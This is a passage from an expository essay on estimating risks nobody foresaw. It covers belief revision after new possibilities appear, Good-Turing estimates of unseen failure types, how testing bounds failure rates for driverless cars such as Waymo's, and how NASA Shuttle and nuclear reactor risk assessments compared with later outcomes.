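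Keeping the ratios looks reasonable in the engineers' case, since the thought of flickering lamps gives them no obvious reason to change their minds about dirt and glare. Steele and Stefánsson describe other cases in which it would be a mistake. In one, you see your partner entering your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which had not occurred to you. A party would explain what you saw, and thinking of it also makes an affair less likely relative to the old possibility that the two are simply good friends.

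A new distinction can have the same effect without adding a new alternative. In another of their examples, someone is wondering whether the foreign-language film at the cinema will be a thriller or a comedy. To add some numbers, suppose they give each genre 50%. Then they realise that the film's language can be easy or difficult. They believe the cinema's owner is rather simple-minded, so they think an easy film is 80% likely. They also expect 70% of easy films but only 30% of difficult ones to be thrillers. The probability of a thriller is now 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%, so the ratio of the two genres' probabilities is no longer one to one.

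Defenders of the rule could divide each case into two steps. The person first becomes aware of the new possibility, which leaves the ratios unchanged, and ordinary learning then changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing motivates the second step, because the person receives no further evidence between the two. Defenders could also say that "they are having an affair" means something different once the person has thought of a party, so the rule never applied to it. Steele and Stefánsson consider this ad hoc, and it would leave the rule with little bearing on real changes of mind.

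In their view, the rule holds when the discovery is irrelevant to the comparison between the old possibilities. That seems right, but people can judge a discovery's relevance only after making it, so the engineers cannot use the rule beforehand to work out which of their present beliefs a discovery would leave unchanged.

Another difficulty is purely logical. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, discusses counterexamples by the philosopher Anna Mahtani. The detector can illustrate the kind of problem they raise. While the engineers think only of dirt and the sun, "the sun is to blame" and "a light source is to blame" each have a probability of one third. Once they discover the lamps, which are also a light source, the rule requires dirt to remain twice as likely as the sun and twice as likely as a light source. Both can hold only if the lamps have a probability of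 zero. Roussos concludes that a theory must first specify how the set of possibilities changes, and only then how probabilities extend to the new set.

A surprise may also make people less confident that their list is complete. Engineers who overlooked the lamps have reason to wonder what else they have overlooked. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) presents a model in which people can learn about their own unawareness from such a discovery. Schipper (2025) shows that even slight doubt about the original probabilities can make someone appear to break the ratio rule.

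The rule does better as a description of behaviour. *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues, 2025) tested it in experiments with events that participants had not foreseen. Participants did not systematically depart from the rule when the new situation still contained elements of the old one. When a complete change of regime was possible, they eventually replaced their old view. In an earlier version of the study, *Reverse Bayesianism*, participants did not seem to expect an unknown event beforehand, which suggests that people do not naturally reserve probability for a catch-all.

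### Counting the types seen only once

In all these cases, the probability of the unknown comes from somebody's judgment. There is one setting in which data can supply it. In the 1940s, Alan Turing and Irving Good were breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, and they needed to estimate the probability of symbols that had not yet appeared in the messages. Their solution, the Good-Turing estimate, is

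chance that the next trial shows an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / number of trials

Suppose the developers run the detector through 10,000 randomly chosen scenes and sort the runs by type of failure, counting runs with no failure as one very common type. If 12 types have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next run will show a new type is about 12/10,000, or 0.12%.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 10,000 runs and treat it as the next run. It would have been a surprise only if its type appears nowhere among the other 9,999, meaning that the type occurred exactly once. This is true of 12 runs, so 12 in 10,000 would have been surprises.

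The mathematics is almost as short. Let pᵢ be the probability of type i. After n trials, the type is still unseen with probability (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected chance of meeting an unseen type next is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The expected value of the Good-Turing estimate is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

The two differ only by one trial. On average the estimate is too high by at most 1/n, which is 0.01 percentage points here. The developers have in effect measured the size of a catch-all without having to imagine the missing types or even know how many there are.

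How far a single estimate may be off depends on how common the different types are, which the developers do not know. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the expected squared error is at most about 0.62/n. With 10,000 runs, the typical error in the worst case is 0.8 percentage points, several times the estimate itself. A weaker guarantee by McAllester and Ortiz, restated in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), is that the estimate lies within about 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability.

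These limits have to hold for every possible distribution of types, and the actual error is often much smaller. But a developer who wants to report 0.12% with a narrow margin has to assume something about the distribution. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without such assumptions, no estimator's error can become small relative to the quantity it estimates.

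### Where the count stops working

Software testers use the same estimate. A fuzzer is a tool that feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares this to an ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest, where the species are paths through the program's code. One fuzzer, AFL, ran 973 million inputs through an image-processing library in a week and found 5,392 paths but no crash. If no error has appeared so far, any input that would expose one must belong to a type that has not appeared either. The chance that the next input exposes an error is therefore at most the chance that it belongs to a new type.

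Böhme restricts this guarantee to inputs that the fuzzer can generate and errors that the monitoring software can recognise. Ecologists have the same limitation, since a net does not catch insects smaller than its mesh. If the detector's developers never test it on snow, the 12 types of error they saw only once give no information about snow. If nobody checks whether the detector mistook a statue for a person, that mistake will not be among the types either.

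The estimate also requires each trial to be a fresh draw from the same source. AFL violates this because it concentrates on inputs similar to those that previously led to something new. Ten minutes into the test on the image library, it had executed 70.5% of the program's statements. A related formula, which extrapolates from statements that only one input had reached, predicted that this would rise to 71.7% over the next five minutes. It rose to 83.3%, because AFL had changed what it was sampling. After the first hour, most predictions were accurate to within a percentage point. Moving a driverless car to another city changes the source in a similar way, but there is no guarantee that the source will stabilise within an hour.

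The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If the developers put every missed pedestrian into one type, there may be no types left that appear only once, and the estimate is zero. If they treat every image as its own type, all 10,000 appear only once and the estimate is 100%. Both estimates are correct, because the next miss will certainly belong to the existing type in the first case, and the next image will certainly differ from all earlier ones in the second. The useful definitions lie in between, and the developers can't tell from the data which to choose.

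*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) shows how much this matters for a device that recognises activities such as walking from body-worn sensors. The paper measures the share of operation that falls into types with fewer than a chosen number of examples. Sorting the recordings by activity alone gave 14 types, adding sensor tilt gave 44, and adding movement intensity gave 78. For the same amount of data, the poorly covered share rose with each refinement. Among 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code, about 95% fell into types with fewer than five examples. These figures include only types that occurred at least once, so they measure thin coverage and not the completely unseen.

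The estimate also doesn't measure severity. The 0.12% is a total for all unseen types, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) points out that most results in this field provide no information about the probability of any single one. Suppose one unseen type is fatal and has a one in 100,000 chance of occurring per run. It has a 90% chance of not appearing in any of the 10,000 runs, and it makes up less than 1% of the 0.12%. The rest might be harmless misreadings. Pal and colleagues include severity by giving each type a weight, such as 0.2 for walking and 1.0 for a fall, but they chose the weights by hand, and nobody can choose a weight for a type that has not been seen.

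### The chance that the calculation is wrong

The Good-Turing estimate needs thousands of similar trials, which do not exist for a disaster that has never happened. For such cases, Ord and colleagues adjust the calculated risk to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Their correction raised one report's figure from one in a billion to about one in a million. Nearly all of the increase came from multiplying two guesses of one in a thousand, the chance that the argument is flawed and the chance of catastrophe if it is, so a better estimate would need better sources for those two numbers.

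Existing records give at least some basis for estimating the chance of a flaw. Besides the retraction rates of scientific papers, Ord and colleagues look at hospitals, where staff do simple arithmetic with lives at stake and dosing errors affect about 1% to 2% of the medicines given. People who write risk assessments are probably more careful and have more time to check, but they are hardly thousands of times better, so Ord and colleagues think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable guess. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of the statistical results. Most were rounding or copying slips, and many such slips would not change a paper's conclusion.

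Another way to estimate the chance that an argument contains an error is to count its steps. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) started up, physicists calculated the risk that its collisions would create an exotic form of matter that could consume the Earth. They used an argument with about 30 steps and put the risk at less than two in a billion per year. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

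Ord and colleagues also split an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, all of which have to be good enough:

P(argument sound) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

This makes it easier to look for relevant records, because the parts fail in different ways. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory they were using, but their model ignored what one form of lithium would add to the explosion. They predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. Kelvin's calculation, by contrast, was missing physics that checking the model against existing theory would not have revealed.

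The second number, the risk if the argument is flawed, is harder to estimate because "the argument is flawed" is a catch-all. It covers both an arithmetic slip that leaves the risk almost unchanged and a false theory that leaves no limit on the risk. We would have to know which flaws are likely to estimate the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, just as the engineers would have needed to know which unimagined causes were likely to put a value on q.

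The case of RHIC shows that a flaw in a safety argument need not mean danger. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space have not destroyed the Earth or the stars. In 2005, when RHIC had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. When they corrected the argument, the calculated limit on the risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. But one case cannot show how often a flaw hides a real danger, and there is no large collection of flawed safety arguments with known outcomes to count.

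Ord and colleagues therefore calculate the highest acceptable chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. They applied this to the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, which some people feared might create a black hole. Suppose society would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance that the argument is flawed, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is, must then stay below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if only one in 10,000 safety arguments of this quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed must be below 0.15%. Writing in 2008, they knew of no argument that justified such a low figure and asked for further work. For a decision, such a limit is often more useful than a guess because it shows what a safety report still has to establish.

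It also shows why extremely small numbers in a safety report carry little information. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking about the black-hole risk mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Suppose the chance of a flaw in the argument is one in a million, and the risk if there is a flaw is also one in a million. Their product is 10⁻¹², which is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing the physicist's figure with 10⁻²⁰ or 10⁻⁶⁰ would barely change the total risk.

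When a decision cannot wait, someone has to estimate the missing probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which compares AI risk with the warnings before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, argues that risk managers regularly have to turn experts' qualitative judgments into probabilities, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice.

Some critics worry that the method would forbid everything, since even dropping a pencil might destroy the world through some unknown mechanism. Ord and colleagues answer that, without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel. This argument is less convincing for a new technology when people have already described ways it could cause a disaster.

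They point out that their own argument could also be flawed. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are mistaken and that readers should take the report's one in a billion at face value. The overall risk is then 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

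## How much does testing without a failure show?

When engineers can't show by argument that a risk is tiny, they can run the system many times and see whether it fails. If a driverless car handles all of 1,000 randomly chosen traffic scenes, its failure rate is probably low, but the test does not show that the rate is zero.

If the car fails in a proportion p of all scenes, and the scenes are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

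(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 1,000 scenes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%.

The 95% means that a car with a failure rate above 0.3% would have had less than a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that this car's rate is below 0.3%, which also depends on how likely such a low rate was before the test.

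### Targets beyond the reach of testing

In civil aviation, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, it leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

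Demonstrating this rate by the rule of three takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) use an even stricter example, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait for the first failure would still be 114 years, and Butler and Finelli note that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

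The numbers are smaller for cars, but still large. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) uses the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. Showing the same for reported injuries would take only 3.9 million miles, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths.

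These figures assume no failures. One death during the test raises the required distance from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars are 20% safer than human drivers, developers need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it.

Testing the parts of a system separately requires much less data than testing the whole system. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, which describes BMW's approach, gives the example of three sensors that stop the car if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. If their errors are independent, the estimated chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 in 100,000. Testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops to reach that estimate, 100 times as many encounters as the sensor tests used.

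BMW's engineers assume independence only for a first analysis, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. Suppose the errors of the two weaker sensors have a correlation of just 0.1. Both sensors would then miss about one pedestrian in 4,000, according to the formula that Gorbett and colleagues use for language models. This is more than 20 times the rate calculated by assuming independence. At this higher rate, there is still a 78% chance that the engineers would see no joint misses in 1,000 encounters.

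Butler and Finelli found the same problem with having several teams write separate versions of a program as a safeguard. Two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours would fail together about once in ten billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually fail together once in ten million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

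### Finding and fixing faults

Developers usually fix the faults they find, so a program improves during testing. Littlewood and Strigini examined the record of a command and control system. After 40 failures and 6,380 units of running time, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures and 74,364 units of running time, it was 1,054 units. The estimate had increased less than fourfold, although the total running time was almost 12 times as long.

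The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Each remaining fault takes longer to find, and removing it helps less. In data from some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running time. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that better statistical models cannot solve this problem, because the failure record contains too little information. Anyone who relies on that record alone has to watch the system for a very long time.

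A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault can make the program. Developers have to run the repaired program for a long time again to be confident that it is even as reliable as before.

### Using what engineers already know

Engineers rarely start a test knowing nothing about the system. Bayesian statistics lets them combine earlier evidence with the test, but they have to put that evidence into numbers. Suppose an engineer starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After n hours without a failure, the plausibility of a rate λ is proportional to e^(−λn), and the probability of another m hours without a failure is

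n / (n + m)

A year of operation without failure therefore gives only an even chance of a second such year. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is again 3/n, but it is now a probability statement about the rate, and it depends on the engineer's starting assumption. If the test produces no failures, a different assumption can change the answer a lot.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called conservative Bayesian inference. Engineers state only what they can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that the car meets our design goal", instead of assigning a probability to every possible failure rate. Many probability distributions over the failure rate fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable result.

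Let p be the failure rate the car must not exceed, ε the stricter rate the designers aimed for, and θ their confidence, before the test, that they achieved it. For a test without failures, the worst case is that a good car only just meets the goal and a bad one only just misses the requirement, since these two are the hardest to tell apart. The confidence after n miles is then

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

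Suppose the car must match Kalra and Paddock's human fatality rate, and its designers aimed to make it 100 times safer. The distance needed for 95% confidence depends strongly on θ.

| Confidence before the test that the car meets the goal | Miles needed without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 477 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that high prior confidence could reduce the required testing to a feasible amount. But the method is conservative only about what the engineers leave unspecified about their prior beliefs. If they claim 90% prior confidence when the evidence supports only 50%, they will report 95% confidence after 69 million miles without a failure, when they should report 68%.

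A single death also greatly increases the miles needed under this method. Zhao and colleagues suggest that even the best possible car might have a fatal hardware failure once in 10¹⁵ miles. The worst case is that good cars are this safe, because a death is then strong evidence that the car is a bad one. In that case, even with 90% prior confidence, the engineers would need about 1.6 billion miles.

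Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that later proved free of safety faults. This works best for simple parts, such as a monitor that brings the car to a stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) that very high confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works, which they consider infeasible for machine learning. A developer could still justify 90% confidence in a learned system, but would need a long record of similar systems to do so.

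### What counts as a trial

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match later use, and that the system stays the same. Each assumption can fail for a learned system that developers keep updating.

Miles driven on the same roads are not fully independent tests. Suppose a fleet drives the same 1,000 miles of streets 10,000 times, or 10 million miles in total. Most of those miles may count as new trials for a fault that depends on traffic, weather and other road users, but the fleet has tested only 1,000 miles' worth of junctions for a fault that depends on a junction's layout. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to such cases by including the engineers' confidence that one failure makes the next more or less likely.

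Sometimes testing should be measured in updates rather than miles. If a bad update could disable every car in a fleet at once, each update is one trial. After 100 updates without such a failure, by the rule of three, the risk could still be as high as 3% per update, regardless of how far the cars have driven.

The second assumption fails when conditions change. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to measure the "stress" of an environment well enough to calculate one site's reliability from the other's. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022) describes machine-learning tools that predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in intensive-care patients. Tools that worked well in one hospital did worse in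 another, and some also became less useful over time at the original hospital, perhaps because new doctors worked differently.

Updates violate the third assumption. When programmers change one line of conventional software, they can often work out which functions it affects. Retraining a neural network can change its response to any input, including ones it used to handle correctly. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and receives a retrained network every four weeks. Each version covers 16 million miles, and driving that far without a fatality shows only that its fatality rate is below about 19 per 100 million miles, or 17 times the human rate.

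Discarding all earlier test miles after every update would waste evidence, since the new version is usually similar to the old one. Zhao and colleagues show how to carry over some of that evidence by stating what is known about how the old and new failure rates are related. They also suggest that the overall rate may stay roughly constant if a simple, unchanging safety system catches most of the network's errors. Both approaches require a judgment about how much the update could have changed, which can't be derived from the old miles.

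### Many rare hazards

A good safety record is also harder to improve when the remaining failures have many different causes, a point that the safety engineer Philip Koopman has made about driverless cars. Suppose a car has 1,000 separate hazards, each of which causes a dangerous event once in 100 million miles. Any one of them is about as rare as a death on US roads. Together they cause

1,000 × (1 / 100,000,000) = 1 event per 100,000 miles

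If the developers fix one hazard, the event rate falls by a thousandth, and the car has an event every 100,100 miles instead of every 100,000. To halve the rate, they have to fix 500 hazards.

A longer test changes this only slowly. In 10 million miles, the developers would see about 100 events, caused by about 95 different hazards. If they fixed all 95 perfectly, 905 would remain, and the average distance between events would rise only from 100,000 to about 110,000 miles. In the next 10 million miles they would see about 90 more events, all from hazards they had never seen. The Good-Turing estimate would have predicted this, since about 90 hazards had appeared exactly once. Even after 100 million miles, about 370 of the original hazards would not have appeared.

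If a single fault caused all the events, the first repair would remove the whole risk. The number of events would at first be the same whether one fault or many caused them, so developers need to record the causes as well as the count. Real systems probably lie in between, with a few common hazards and many rare ones. The software faults that surfaced once in 5,000 years suggest that the number of rare hazards can be very large.

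### What 271 million driverless miles show

The largest test of these ideas so far comes from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, which publishes its crash data. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

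| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Any airbag deployed | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference in injury crashes overall. The rates correspond to about 180 crashes for Waymo, where human drivers would have had about 1,020. If we treat the human figure as exact, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%. Serious crashes are much rarer, with about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, but the low end of their 95% interval is still a reduction of about 85%.

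These intervals don't account for bias in the comparison. Waymo raised the injury figure for human drivers to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The airbag comparison has no such correction and still gives 82%, so under-reporting can't account for most of the difference.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than for human drivers overall, but a higher rate in Austin, according to *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (Benzinga, 2026). Waymo's figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes. The two Austin results are compatible because Waymo's figures run to 2026 and count only more serious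 outcomes. Still, the Institute's analysis shows that an average over several cities can hide a poor result in one of them.

The record is therefore strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injuries than human drivers on the roads where they operate. It is much weaker evidence about deaths. The total distance is just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated, and their figure applies only if there are no deaths over that distance. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because it considers the mileage too low for a statistically significant result.

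The large drop in serious injuries makes a high death rate less likely, since many of the same mistakes cause both. Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But these were all crashes between human drivers, so the simulation could not include the kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

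Waymo's total mileage also combines many software releases, so the current release has driven only part of it. Waymo argues that combining them is a fair way to measure the overall effect of its service, and notes that recent miles make up a growing share. It uses a separate process to decide whether each new release is safe enough.

If a kind of accident has not happened in 271 million miles, the rule of three gives an upper bound on its rate of about one per 90 million miles, assuming that every mile counts as an independent trial of the same system. At that rate, a fleet driving 4 million miles a week could have such an accident about twice a year. If the same system drove all of the nearly 3 trillion miles that Americans travel by road each year, there could be about 33,000 such accidents a year, roughly the number of people killed on US roads in 2013.

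Even this bound applies only to the conditions in the record. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. The comparison also leaves out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. None of the five areas gets much snow, so for driving in snow n is close to zero and 3/n gives no useful bound.

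## How large have unforeseen risks turned out to be?

Engineers often have to estimate risks before a system has any operating record, but in older industries some of those estimates can now be compared with what happened. The best evidence comes from spaceflight. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a study for NASA, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett conclude that in a complex system with little operating experience, the risks engineers missed or underrated are typically about four times as large as the risks they calculated.

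### Adding up the accidents on a list

Engineers usually calculate the risk of a spacecraft or a nuclear plant by probabilistic risk assessment. They list the scenarios that could lead to an accident, break each one into steps, and estimate the probability of every step from tests, records of similar parts or judgment. Suppose a fuel valve sticks on 1 flight in 200, and the backup valve fails in 1 out of 50 such cases. This scenario has a probability of 1/200 × 1/50, or 1 in 10,000 per flight. If all the scenarios are rare and distinct, the total risk is close to their sum:

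P(loss) ≈ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

Two more scenarios, at 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000, bring the total to 1 in 1,250. Now suppose a weak seal also destroys 1 flight in 100, but nobody has listed it. The total stays at 1 in 1,250, although the true risk is about 1 in 93. Listing the seal with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would be almost as bad, because the total would barely change.

The method's central assumption, according to a discussion paper by SATW, the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences, is that engineers can identify the events and their probabilities in advance. This assumption holds fairly well for combinations of component failures that spread along the connections the designers intended. Dezfuli, Everett and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of NASA Safety Thresholds and Goals in Achieving Adequate Safety*, write that the scenarios engineers miss typically involve organisational problems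 or complex interactions between parts that were never meant to affect each other. Tests of separate subsystems tend not to reveal such interactions, and testing the whole vehicle under flight conditions is too expensive to do often.

### Thirty years of Shuttle estimates

NASA's Space Shuttle, a reusable crewed spacecraft, flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and two of those flights killed everyone on board. Challenger broke apart during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, after hot gas escaped past a rubber seal called an O-ring in one of its booster rockets. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth in 2003 because a piece of insulating foam had punctured its wing during launch.

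Benjamin and colleagues list the estimates of the risk of losing a crew that analysts made over the years.

| Date | Estimated risk per flight | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Engineering judgment |
| 1983 | 1 in 35 | More use of failure data |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | First in-house risk assessment, covering only some systems |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Similar, but without combining the parts of the vehicle |
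| 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 | Full risk assessments after Columbia |

The public estimates were even more optimistic. In 1981 NASA assured Americans that the Shuttle was as safe as a Boeing 747, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. Before Challenger, managers put the chance of an accident at 1 in 100,000, according to Jones (2021) in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. Two Shuttles were lost in 135 flights, a rate of about 1 in 68. The 1983 estimate, which drew on failure data, was much closer to this rate than the 1982 judgment, and closer than the incomplete 1998 assessment.

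But 1 in 68 is an average across all flights, and NASA kept changing the vehicle. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used the latest risk model to estimate the risk at earlier dates. The model included lessons from both accidents and three decades of flights, and Hamlin adapted it to the vehicle's design at each date. The estimate for the first flight was 1 in 12. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, then fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger. It later rose by about 80% when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam, which caused more debris to hit the vehicle. Changes after Columbia reduced it by about 35%. Over the whole programme, the risk fell almost tenfold.

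Benjamin and colleagues used the same model to estimate what a careful assessment would have shown at the time. They left most of it unchanged, but gave debris strikes and solid rocket motor failure, the two hazards behind the accidents, the much lower probabilities that NASA assigned to them at the end of the programme. This lowers the estimated risk for the first flight from 1 in 12 to about 1 in 42. Before flight 25, the true risk was about five times what such an assessment would have shown, and before flight 87 it was about three times.

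Engineers knew before Challenger that O-rings could fail at low temperatures, and before Columbia that foam could damage the vehicle, so neither accident involved an unknown unknown. They underestimated both dangers, partly because earlier flights had gone well and partly because they had not tested their models over the full range of flight conditions. Benjamin and colleagues think few completely unknown hazards remained by the first flight, since much of the rocket technology was mature and NASA had tested the new parts extensively. The factor of five therefore mainly measures how much people underestimated hazards they had already identified.

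Massie and Morris, in *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, describe a similar mistake before the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts during a ground test in 1967. NASA had studied fire in flight, and its procedure was to let the air out of the cabin. But nobody had fully understood how dangerous an ignition would be in pure oxygen, and NASA had not classified the ground test as hazardous.

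### How much depends on hindsight

The factors of three and five come from a model, and the flights alone can't confirm them. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, the first 25 flights would have had about two losses on average, with a 37% chance of one or none. At 1 in 42, the chance of at least one loss would have been 45%, so the loss of Challenger is compatible with either figure. The case for the higher risk rests on what investigators learned about seals and foam. That is good evidence, but Hamlin acknowledges that these risks are easy to point to 30 years later.

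The factor also depends on what an assessor in 1981 would have believed. The two hazards made up nearly three quarters of the 1 in 12 risk. An assessor who gave them half their true probability would have calculated a total of about 1 in 19, and the true risk would have been only 1.6 times as high. The managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 suggests that such an assessor would have been unusually cautious.

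Other biases work in both directions. Hazards that never caused an accident, and that nobody has recognised since, are missing from the model, which makes the factor too low. But a programme that lost two crews is more likely to show underestimated risks than one that was lucky. Early estimates can also be far too pessimistic. Jones reports that a NASA assessment during Apollo gave the programme less than a 5% chance of success, but six of the seven missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded, and all seven crews came home. NASA's administrator had found the number so damaging that he ended numerical risk analysis. Jones blames this decision for the Shuttle's risky design, which had no escape system for the crew.

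### Rockets, reactors and aircraft

Uncrewed rockets have failed often enough for analysts to count the failures directly. Benjamin and colleagues collected data on 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. About 28% of each system's first five launches, taken together, failed to reach orbit, compared with about 7% of all 3,665 launches.

Some of this fourfold difference reflects better technology, so it is only a rough measure of what engineers had failed to foresee. Nobody had made a risk assessment for most of these rockets, so the researchers inferred the unforeseen share from how the failure rate fell. They estimate that the initial risk was about ten times the known part for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which engineers developed under extreme time pressure, and about three times the known part for the American Atlas. Delta had almost no unforeseen risk at first,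 because its designers started from an older rocket, Thor, which had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and replaced the parts that had proved unreliable.

As long as unforeseen faults dominated, the total risk typically halved about every 40 flights, because engineers fixed each cause as soon as it appeared. The risk fell much faster than it did for the imaginary car with 1,000 equally rare hazards, which suggests that a few common faults caused most of the early failures.

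Nuclear accidents provide similar but much weaker evidence. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first full modern risk assessment, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's reactors had run for a combined 15,080 years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 5,000 years. This is four times the predicted rate. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a known risk. At Three Mile Island the control room lacked adequate diagnostic instruments, and at Chernobyl the operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses did not then include.

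If the prediction had been correct for all these reactors, the probability of three or more accidents would have been about 4%, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. In addition, the study was about American reactors, and Chernobyl had a very different design. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the factor was initially as high as ten, because the first two accidents happened within about 4,000 reactor-years. This is less convincing, because stopping a count soon after an accident tends to make the rate look high.

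Early failure rates were up to 12 times those of the mature systems for aircraft and electrical equipment, and up to six times for US Army equipment such as helicopters and missiles. Benjamin and colleagues attribute a factor of two to improved technology, by analogy with the Shuttle. That leaves factors of up to six and three, respectively, for risks that engineers had missed or underrated.

### A reserve for risks that are not on the list

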